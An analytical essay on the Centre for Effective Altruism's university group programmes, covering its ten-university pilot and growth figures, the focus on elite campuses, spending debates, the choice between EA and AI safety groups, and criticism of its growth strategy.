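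(A high rating doesn't settle whether retreats persuade people fairly.)

In December 2024, the Uni Groups Team announced in *Uni Groups Team's Quick takes* that it would not run its usual winter retreat or the next summer internship. It considered both fairly valuable, but it had the equivalent of fewer than three full-time staff and wanted to concentrate on OSP, hiring and grants. It left open the possibility of a summer retreat, which would give organisers more time to prepare for the academic year.

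The loss of the internship was significant. More than 125 people had applied for its two places in 2024. Sam Robinson, a 2023 intern, had stayed on as a contractor and become the main person behind the team's next big project.

### The ten-university pilot

That project was a pilot offering more intensive support to groups at ten prestigious universities: Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. It began in July 2024, several weeks before the ordinary OSP round, with 15 organisers, each of whom had their own mentor. The organisers met in Boston in August to plan the term, and CEA scheduled a workshop for November on what to do with students who had finished the intro fellowship.

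The Boston retreat got a rating of 9.5 or 9.6 (CEA published both figures on the same day). Organisers' motivation to do this work rose from 7.2 to 8.4 out of 10, but CEA didn't report whether the increase lasted into the term.

In October 2024, the team set targets for each group to reach in the 2026–27 academic year:

- at least eight new highly engaged people taking significant action because of EA principles
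- at least 50 students completing an intro fellowship
- 15 to 20 members attending an EA Global or EAGx conference
- a written process for handing the group over to new organisers.

CEA also wanted at least seven of the ten groups to have identified their next organisers and made strong succession plans by 2025–26. *Updates on CEA’s Pilot University Program* describes these as initial goals that might change, and discourages organisers from pursuing them naively.

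CEA had used the figure of eight before, in its Campus Specialist programme, when it hoped that each of a dozen campus centres would help at least eight people a year begin a career on the world's most important problems. Those centres were to have offices and full-time staff. CEA ended the programme in 2022 after finding, among other difficulties, that its weekly remote management calls helped less than it had hoped. The pilot therefore aimed for a similar number with students in charge, though "taking significant action" is probably an easier standard to meet than starting a career.

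The first results were good. Pijpers reported that applications for the autumn 2024 fellowship averaged 32 per group, up from 14 a year earlier. The earlier data were incomplete, and two of the groups had received no applications in 2023, so part of the rise came from reviving groups. Applications also don't measure how many people attended for the full eight weeks, which takes much more effort than applying.

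Li and colleagues later published figures for the whole of 2025, alongside those for groups receiving CEA's ordinary support.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: people at introductory events | 205 | 638 | +211% |
| Pilot: fellowship graduates | 113 | 235 | +108% |
| Pilot: highly engaged members | 36 | 84 | +133% |
| Ordinary support: people at introductory events | about 1,000 | about 1,500 | +50% |
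| Ordinary support: fellowship graduates | about 650 | about 700 | +8% |
| Ordinary support: highly engaged members | about 200 | about 275 | +38% |

(The original growth column gives 233% for the pilot's highly engaged members, but going from 36 to 84 is a rise of 133%. The fellowship figure for the pilot and the engaged-member figure for ordinary groups contain the same kind of mistake, so the percentages here come from the counts.)

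The pilot groups grew much faster than the others, which is some evidence that the extra help worked. But they weren't a random sample. Several were doing badly when the pilot began, and a nearly inactive group at a famous university may be easier to improve than one that is doing reasonably well. Li and colleagues said they were not yet modelling counterfactual impact.

CEA didn't say how many groups its 2025 figures covered. If there were still ten pilot groups, they averaged about 8.4 highly engaged members and 23 or 24 fellowship graduates each. If the pilot had expanded, both averages would be lower. CEA's target for highly engaged members counts only new people each year, while the total of 84 appears to include everyone who was highly engaged at the time, so the groups may not have met it even though 8.4 would be enough. The average number of fellowship graduates was less than half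 of the 50 that CEA wants. The target year runs until June 2027, so it's too early to call the pilot a success or a failure.

CEA has also reorganised since these results. According to Pijpers's Forum profile, it split the university groups team into two.

### 200 campuses by 2024

One of McCurdy's slides from 2022, in *The Importance of Building EA Communities at Universities*, shows support growing from 15 universities in spring 2021 to 65 in autumn 2022 and, with a question mark, 200 in 2024. The 2022 figure was almost exactly right, since 63 groups completed UGAP that autumn. But OSP accepted 66 groups two years later, about a third of the slide's figure for 2024.

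The gap is smaller if you count every university group that CEA had to support, which was more than 150 by autumn 2023, though some may have received only occasional help. McCurdy had also hoped to reach most students on the 200 campuses. More students may have heard about effective altruism than went to an event, but only 638 people came to the pilot groups' introductory events in 2025, at universities with well over 100,000 students between them.

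McCurdy wrote in a 2023 comment that the number of new groups had roughly levelled off at 20 to 40 a term. This was partly because there was less money after FTX collapsed, and the university team responded by accepting only stronger organisers. The team also turned some groups away. In autumn 2024, for example, 85 groups applied to OSP and 66 got in.

Groups also keep fading when their organisers graduate. McCurdy ended her 2022 talk with the example of Stanford, whose group was thriving in 2015 and then went quiet for several years. It recovered well enough that CEA later named Stanford's 2020 group as a model for the pilot. Yet in 2025 Stanford was again among the groups that CEA said it had revived. With that much turnover, a programme can help dozens of new groups every year without the total rising much, so the pilot's targets for succession matter at least as much as its targets for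 recruitment.

### Fifteen people from one group

McCurdy's strongest evidence for university groups is her list of 15 people from her old group at Yale who now work on global catastrophic risks. She wrote that all of them had graduated within the last five years and many had started in very impactful roles within two years. Some advise on how to spend hundreds of millions of dollars, some have founded organisations, and at least one is in political office. The group's former members also include the head of a large global health organisation and a researcher at GiveWell, which recommends charities.

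Fifteen people is a lot for a group that had about 25 active members in 2019, even if the list covers several years. The group probably made a difference to at least one of them. But many Yale graduates go into politics and policy anyway, and McCurdy has not published an account of what each person would have done without the group. She also grants that her group wasn't typical.

The list is weaker evidence for CEA's programmes than for student groups in general. McCurdy was running the Yale group before UGAP existed, so UGAP can't explain how that group got started. To judge UGAP itself, it would be more useful to look at people who joined one of the 63 groups in autumn 2022. Many of them have now graduated, and if McCurdy is right about how quickly some careers advance, CEA could start looking for results now.

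CEA has begun to track something similar across all its programmes, using LinkedIn to count people who hold a high-impact job and took part in a CEA programme in the previous three years. Li and colleagues estimated that this number rose from about 2,250 in 2024 to 2,700 in 2025. Around 30% of the increase came from professionals who already had such jobs when they first came to CEA, and the team did not claim that its programmes had caused the other career changes. Still, a job is easier to check than an organiser's opinion of who is highly engaged. To judge UGAP by this measure, CEA would need to count the people who came through UGAP groups separately and compare them with similar students whose universities had no group or whose organisers had no mentor.

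## Which universities, people and causes should get the support?

All ten universities in CEA's pilot are famous. CEA had already given such places extra help through a separate programme for "focus universities", chosen partly by rankings and partly by how many politicians, prize winners and very rich people had studied there. When CEA ended that programme in April 2022, it explained that some of the staff had wanted to do things that seemed to belong elsewhere, such as building up the AI safety field directly. Open Philanthropy took over the work.

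### Elite universities

The Forum user kta got involved in EA at a university that wasn't on the list. In *My lament to EA* (2024), kta described reading about the policy and feeling less "worthy" of being in the movement, as if CEA had favourite children. Others sent kta private messages saying they had felt the same. kta had always understood the reasons for the decision, and was a little sad that so many of the comments argued about whether it was correct.

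McCurdy replied that she had also been uncomfortable with the idea at first, because she knew many brilliant people who hadn't gone to those universities. She believed that most people with extremely high-impact careers would come from elsewhere, which was part of the reason for setting up UGAP. But a small team can only give intensive help to a few groups, and top universities have the highest concentration of people who later become very influential, partly because of selection and partly because of the unfair advantages students get once there.

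These claims can both be true. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one in 100 students at elite universities will become very influential, and one in 2,000 elsewhere. If elite universities have 50,000 students and the others have 5 million, 500 of the influential people will come from elite universities and 2,500 from the others. Five in six will come from elsewhere, but each student an organiser meets on an elite campus is still 20 times as likely to be one of them.

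Guy Raveh granted that the claim about concentration might be true but objected that CEA's response to it accepted an unequal world instead of trying to change it. He also thought CEA treated community building as a way to funnel individuals into existing positions, when EA could be building a more diverse community that would think better about what to change. Another commenter replied that helping students at less selective American universities is neither neglected nor especially cost-effective in itself, and that EA groups at those universities still got more outside help than most student clubs do.

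I find Raveh's second point harder to answer than the first.

 A community drawn mostly from a few rich universities may share the same blind spots, and counting influential alumni wouldn't reveal them.

Arepo, another commenter, objected that universities are the places with the highest concentration only if you don't sort people in any other way, such as by department. Arepo knew someone who had chosen a stronger department at a lower-ranked university, and later found that both immigration authorities and EA organisations marked them down for it. Arepo wanted CEA to build and publish a better model, perhaps with extra weight for the top departments in each country. This is a good argument about how to judge job applicants, but it applies less well to student groups, which usually recruit from the whole university. American undergraduates are also often free to choose any subject once they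 get in.

How much extra help the top universities get also matters. One commenter pointed out that funders who give Oxford its hundredth dollar before giving a middling university its first are assuming that the hundredth does more good. An organiser from Chile, who had started a group through UGAP and had just joined CEA's groups team, said returns at top universities fall quickly because they have a limited number of good organisers to support.

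In an October 2024 comment on *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program*, Pijpers estimated that since May his team had spent about 20% of its time on the pilot and at least 30% on broad support. If all the broad support had gone to the 66 groups in that autumn's OSP round, each pilot group would have received at most four or five times as much staff time as an ordinary group. Pijpers was sad that so few people have outsized opportunities to shape the world, but he thought CEA should try to reach them, and he felt better about doing so now that its broad support was well established.

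That ratio seems defensible if the concentration of influential people is close to as high as McCurdy thinks. But kta's reaction is a drawback of the policy, and it affects the group of students that, by McCurdy's own account, most people with high-impact careers will come from.

### How much to spend on a campus

In *FTX/CEA* (April 2022), written when FTX was still giving away money, Jack Lewars asked both organisations to publish the rough calculations behind their spending. Several students had told him they were anxious or scornful about the money their groups received. One said CEA had sent $5,000 to a group that didn't need it, with instructions to spend it on dinners.

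McCurdy replied that CEA hadn't sent money to any group that didn't ask, though someone might have encouraged a group to ask for more. She justified the spending by comparing CEA with Facebook, McKinsey and Goldman Sachs, which she said each spend about $1 million a year at every university where they recruit. She thought spending at least as much as McKinsey would be worth it in expectation, given how much good a person can do over a career. CEA's planned $1.5 million for that year came to about $20,000 per campus, a fiftieth of the figure she gave for the firms.

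The $1 million figure is poorly supported. When someone asked for a source, another commenter argued that recruiting staff, offices and management must cost each firm at least that much, but didn't link to any evidence. A third commenter found that American employers spent an average of $6,110 per university hire in 2018. At that rate, $1 million would pay for more than 160 hires from a single campus. Elite firms probably spend far more than average on each hire, but the gap is large.

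Lucas Lewit-Mendes made the more basic objection that CEA should compare its groups with other effective charities if its donors would otherwise give to them. He suggested a comparison with the programmes that GiveWell funds at the margin, which were then thought to be about five times as cost-effective as giving cash to poor people. McKinsey's spending would then matter only as evidence that recruiting students works. Nathan Barnard thought it was such evidence, and that the next step was to compare the value of one more recruit with that of malaria nets. Lewit-Mendes wasn't sure that a bank's recruiting budget was much evidence that buying dinner for EA students works.

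Dalton, CEA's head at the time, put the value of one more high-performing EA, someone who wouldn't otherwise have got involved, in the tens of millions of dollars. If the value is $10 million, spending $20,000 on a campus breaks even with a one in 500 chance of producing such a person, and spending $1 million breaks even with a one in ten chance. Almost any sensible budget looks good at that valuation, so the case for spending depends almost entirely on whether the valuation is right. Dalton had based it partly on other people's estimates, which he wasn't sure he could share.

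McCurdy withdrew one claim, that careers at the firms were probably neutral for the world at best, after a commenter called Larks listed what the firms do for their customers. She said she had worded it too strongly and had only meant that EA careers do much more good on average.

The commenter rossaokod made the most useful suggestion, which was to take the 30 to 40 universities where CEA most wanted professional organisers and randomly choose half to get them a year before the rest. This would have delayed some groups but given CEA the comparison its later evaluations lacked.

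### Organisers or members?

In 2025, McCurdy acknowledged that while she ran CEA's university programmes, their support for student groups had been aimed mostly at the organisers rather than the students who attended. She was replying to a Forum user who had written about their experiences in the community and described a situation involving a group organiser.

CEA wanted the groups to go well too, but it put its extra effort into organisers because it thought much of the impact came through them. McCurdy called this focus unintuitive and could see why it might seem misleading to someone who hadn't been told about it. CEA had explained it at retreats and in parts of its training, but not consistently in its other materials. She said this inconsistency was an oversight and apologised.

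The Chilean organiser is an example of how the strategy was meant to work. UGAP helped them start a group, they got career advice and more mentoring, and then CEA hired them. CEA could count this as a success even if few of the group's members ever acted on the ideas. But a student who doesn't know about the strategy may spend the whole term worrying about the members, even though the programme's designers expect much of the benefit to come from the student's own career.

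McCurdy said CEA had since put more emphasis on making groups good overall. It still thinks much of the value comes from a small, highly engaged core, which often includes organisers. The pilot's targets, which count members and fellowship graduates, fit this newer approach better.

### EA groups or AI safety groups

By 2023, many organisers were wondering whether to run an EA group at all. That June, McCurdy wrote a post to help them choose between an EA group, an AI safety group and a mixture of the two. She was fairly confused about the question and thought both kinds of group could be very valuable. Jeyapragasan had already written a post that was more favourable to AI safety groups, so McCurdy concentrated on reasons not to run an AI safety group. She wrote for people who already thought AI safety might be the most important problem.

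She started with personal fit. Someone who runs a technical AI safety group needs to know the subject well, or be excited about learning it, and may have to impress professors. Someone can care about impact without being fascinated by machine learning. Since EA groups also produce AI safety researchers, an excellent EA group might produce more of them than a mediocre AI safety group. But she thought that people could develop new interests, and that AI safety groups also needed people to run discussions and send emails on time.

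Next she argued that EA groups had lasted for years, while the successful AI safety groups were about a year old. Those AI safety groups were also at top universities and had unusually talented organisers and a lot of money, so other groups might not be able to copy them. This is a fair warning, though much of it applies equally to her own evidence from Yale. She also worried that one kind of group might crowd out the other, just as EA groups had replaced almost all the separate student groups for 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can.

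Her third consideration was keeping options open. A new cause might turn out to be more important, or AI safety might come to need people more attracted to EA's general ideas. She admitted that many successful movements had focused on one specific problem.

Finally, she thought AI safety groups might more easily do harm. They could lead students into work that makes AI more powerful without making it safer, or annoy professors and damage the field's reputation. She guessed that student groups made little difference to the first problem because commercial pressure was already so strong. She also worried that AI safety courses did less to build habits of careful thinking than EA courses did, and she didn't think EA groups were superb at this either.

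The objection McCurdy ranked weakest was that undergraduate clubs may not suit AI safety. If the field needs theorists, senior researchers and project managers, you might look for them through talent searches, PhD programmes and consulting firms. The AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT seemed more promising to her because of the kind of work they did, so organisers should ask whether they themselves would be good at running a research programme.

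She ended with a rough picture of what she wanted to see in a year or two. The 5 to 15 best universities for AI would have strong AI safety groups with paid staff and links to academics. They would also have EA groups, where people could compare causes and return if they changed their minds. The EA groups wouldn't try to recruit as many people as possible. CEA would continue to help start EA groups elsewhere.

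CEA was already mentoring some AI safety organisers through OSP. In December 2023, Agustín Covarrubias's *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support* set out a plan to develop this support at CEA and then move it to an independent organisation within about six months. Covarrubias wanted to build a library of advice for new organisers and a separate mentoring scheme, the Fieldbuilder Support Program, possibly with technical training. The new project would have its own name and public identity, partly because OSP was closely associated with EA and many potential organisers might come from outside the movement. In October 2024, CEA said it had piloted and spun off this support over the past year.

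McCurdy had spent much of that year helping to set up the new organisation, but in her Boston talk that autumn she argued that people had moved too far towards AI safety. She still thought groups for single causes were good, but she wanted a little more effort to go into EA groups, because the movement had taken pandemics and AI seriously before most people did and its members were willing to change direction when they learned something new. She quoted Eli Rose, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, who had spent hundreds of hours studying what leads people into careers that make a real difference. He was surprised by how often the main answer was "EA and related ideas".

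Rose's finding is good evidence about the past. But many of those people chose their careers when hardly anyone outside EA talked about risks from AI, so EA may have been their only way into the field. A student who is worried about AI in 2026 has plenty of other places to start. The argument from flexibility has held up better. An EA group can help a member who decides that something else matters more than AI, which an AI safety group can't easily do.

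McCurdy also told the audience not to despair about the movement's reputation after FTX, since only about 2% of people had heard of EA. She acknowledged that awareness might be higher in some elite circles. The pilot groups recruit from those circles, so the 2% figure isn't very reassuring for their organisers.

CEA has kept to this division of labour by choosing not to become an AI organisation. Its university groups grew in 2025, but we can't tell from this how AI safety groups did that year, or whether the two kinds of group competed for the same students.

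### Depth or growth

After putting growth aside in 2024, CEA made it the centre of its next strategy. In *Stewardship*, CEA's chief executive Zachary Robinson and chief of staff Oscar Howie (2025) argued that if EA's principles are the best way to improve the world, more people should use them. They also thought growth would show funders and the public that EA had recovered from FTX. They promised not to pursue growth regardless of the harm it might do, and listed risks such as attracting bad actors or making the community think less carefully.

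Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, was uneasy about this. McCurdy, who led the growth work, agreed that trying to maximise growth would probably be counterproductive. She wanted moderate growth over several years, which included growth among people already involved and keeping existing members. She thought some programmes, like the newsletter, should be open to anyone, but said she was actively fighting to keep lower entry standards "off the table" for those that expect people to know more, such as EA Global. She admitted that CEA might give growth too much weight simply because it was better equipped for that than for its other goals.

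Nanda replied that they probably didn't disagree much about what to do. He still found "growth" an unhelpful word because it made him think about short-term numbers instead of a healthy community.

McCurdy had a reason to think that groups could grow without recruiting people who care less about EA's principles. A study at New York University suggested that students who sympathised with EA's ideas outnumbered those who both sympathised and knew about EA by more than five to one, though she noted some doubts about its methods. Even if the ratio is right, agreeing with a description of EA in a survey is much easier than changing your career.

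CEA aimed for its programmes to grow by 7.5 to 10% in 2025 and reported that they grew by 20 to 25% without any increase in spending. Li and colleagues said the growth hadn't lowered the programmes' quality or entry standards.

Harri Besceli, who worked on CEA's groups team from 2016 to 2021, thought CEA was counting the wrong things. In *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA* (2026), Besceli argued that EA was ceasing to be an open question about how to do the most good, however many people joined. Besceli wrote that experienced members were avoiding the EA label and drifting away from local groups, and that newcomers were being led towards answers organisers had already chosen.

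Besceli's best evidence came from managing CEA's Community Building Grants, which fund group organisers. When CEA decided whether to renew a grant, it mainly looked for members who had gone on to jobs that might have a large impact. This gave organisers a reason to steer people towards jobs that CEA would recognise. Besceli now thinks this approach was a mistake, and compared it to paying a university careers adviser according to how many students enter particular professions.

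Tristan Katz replied that EA has always been about acting on answers as well as looking for them. A science teacher can explain the causes of climate change and encourage pupils to work on it while still teaching them to question things. That seems right, but a science teacher's job doesn't usually depend on how many pupils become climate scientists. Another commenter questioned whether EA was dying, citing a 2024 survey in which members' overall satisfaction stayed stable. Longer-standing members were less satisfied, which fits Besceli's account, but the survey was too early to show the effects of the growth strategy.

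McCurdy thought reasonable people could disagree about how much to prioritise growth, and that there were real downsides either way. She defended measuring whether people act on the ideas, and asked for evidence of places where CEA's work was making the community less healthy. A headcount of high-impact jobs won't provide that evidence. If one member takes a job at an AI company because everyone in the group admires it, and another takes the same job after a year of doubt and careful reading, CEA's figures will count them equally. CEA could at least avoid making organisers' funding depend on where members end up working, so that organisers don't have a financial interest in the count.

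To concentrate on growth, CEA stopped offering non-monetary support, such as help and advice, to the organisers it paid through Community Building Grants. McCurdy thought this was the right decision but said that it was a real loss, and that a genuine strategy should involve giving up things that are painful to lose.

CEA may move somewhat towards Besceli's view. In *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026), the Forum's outgoing lead expected that from 2027 CEA's strategy would start to include working out how to do the most good, as well as getting people to do it.
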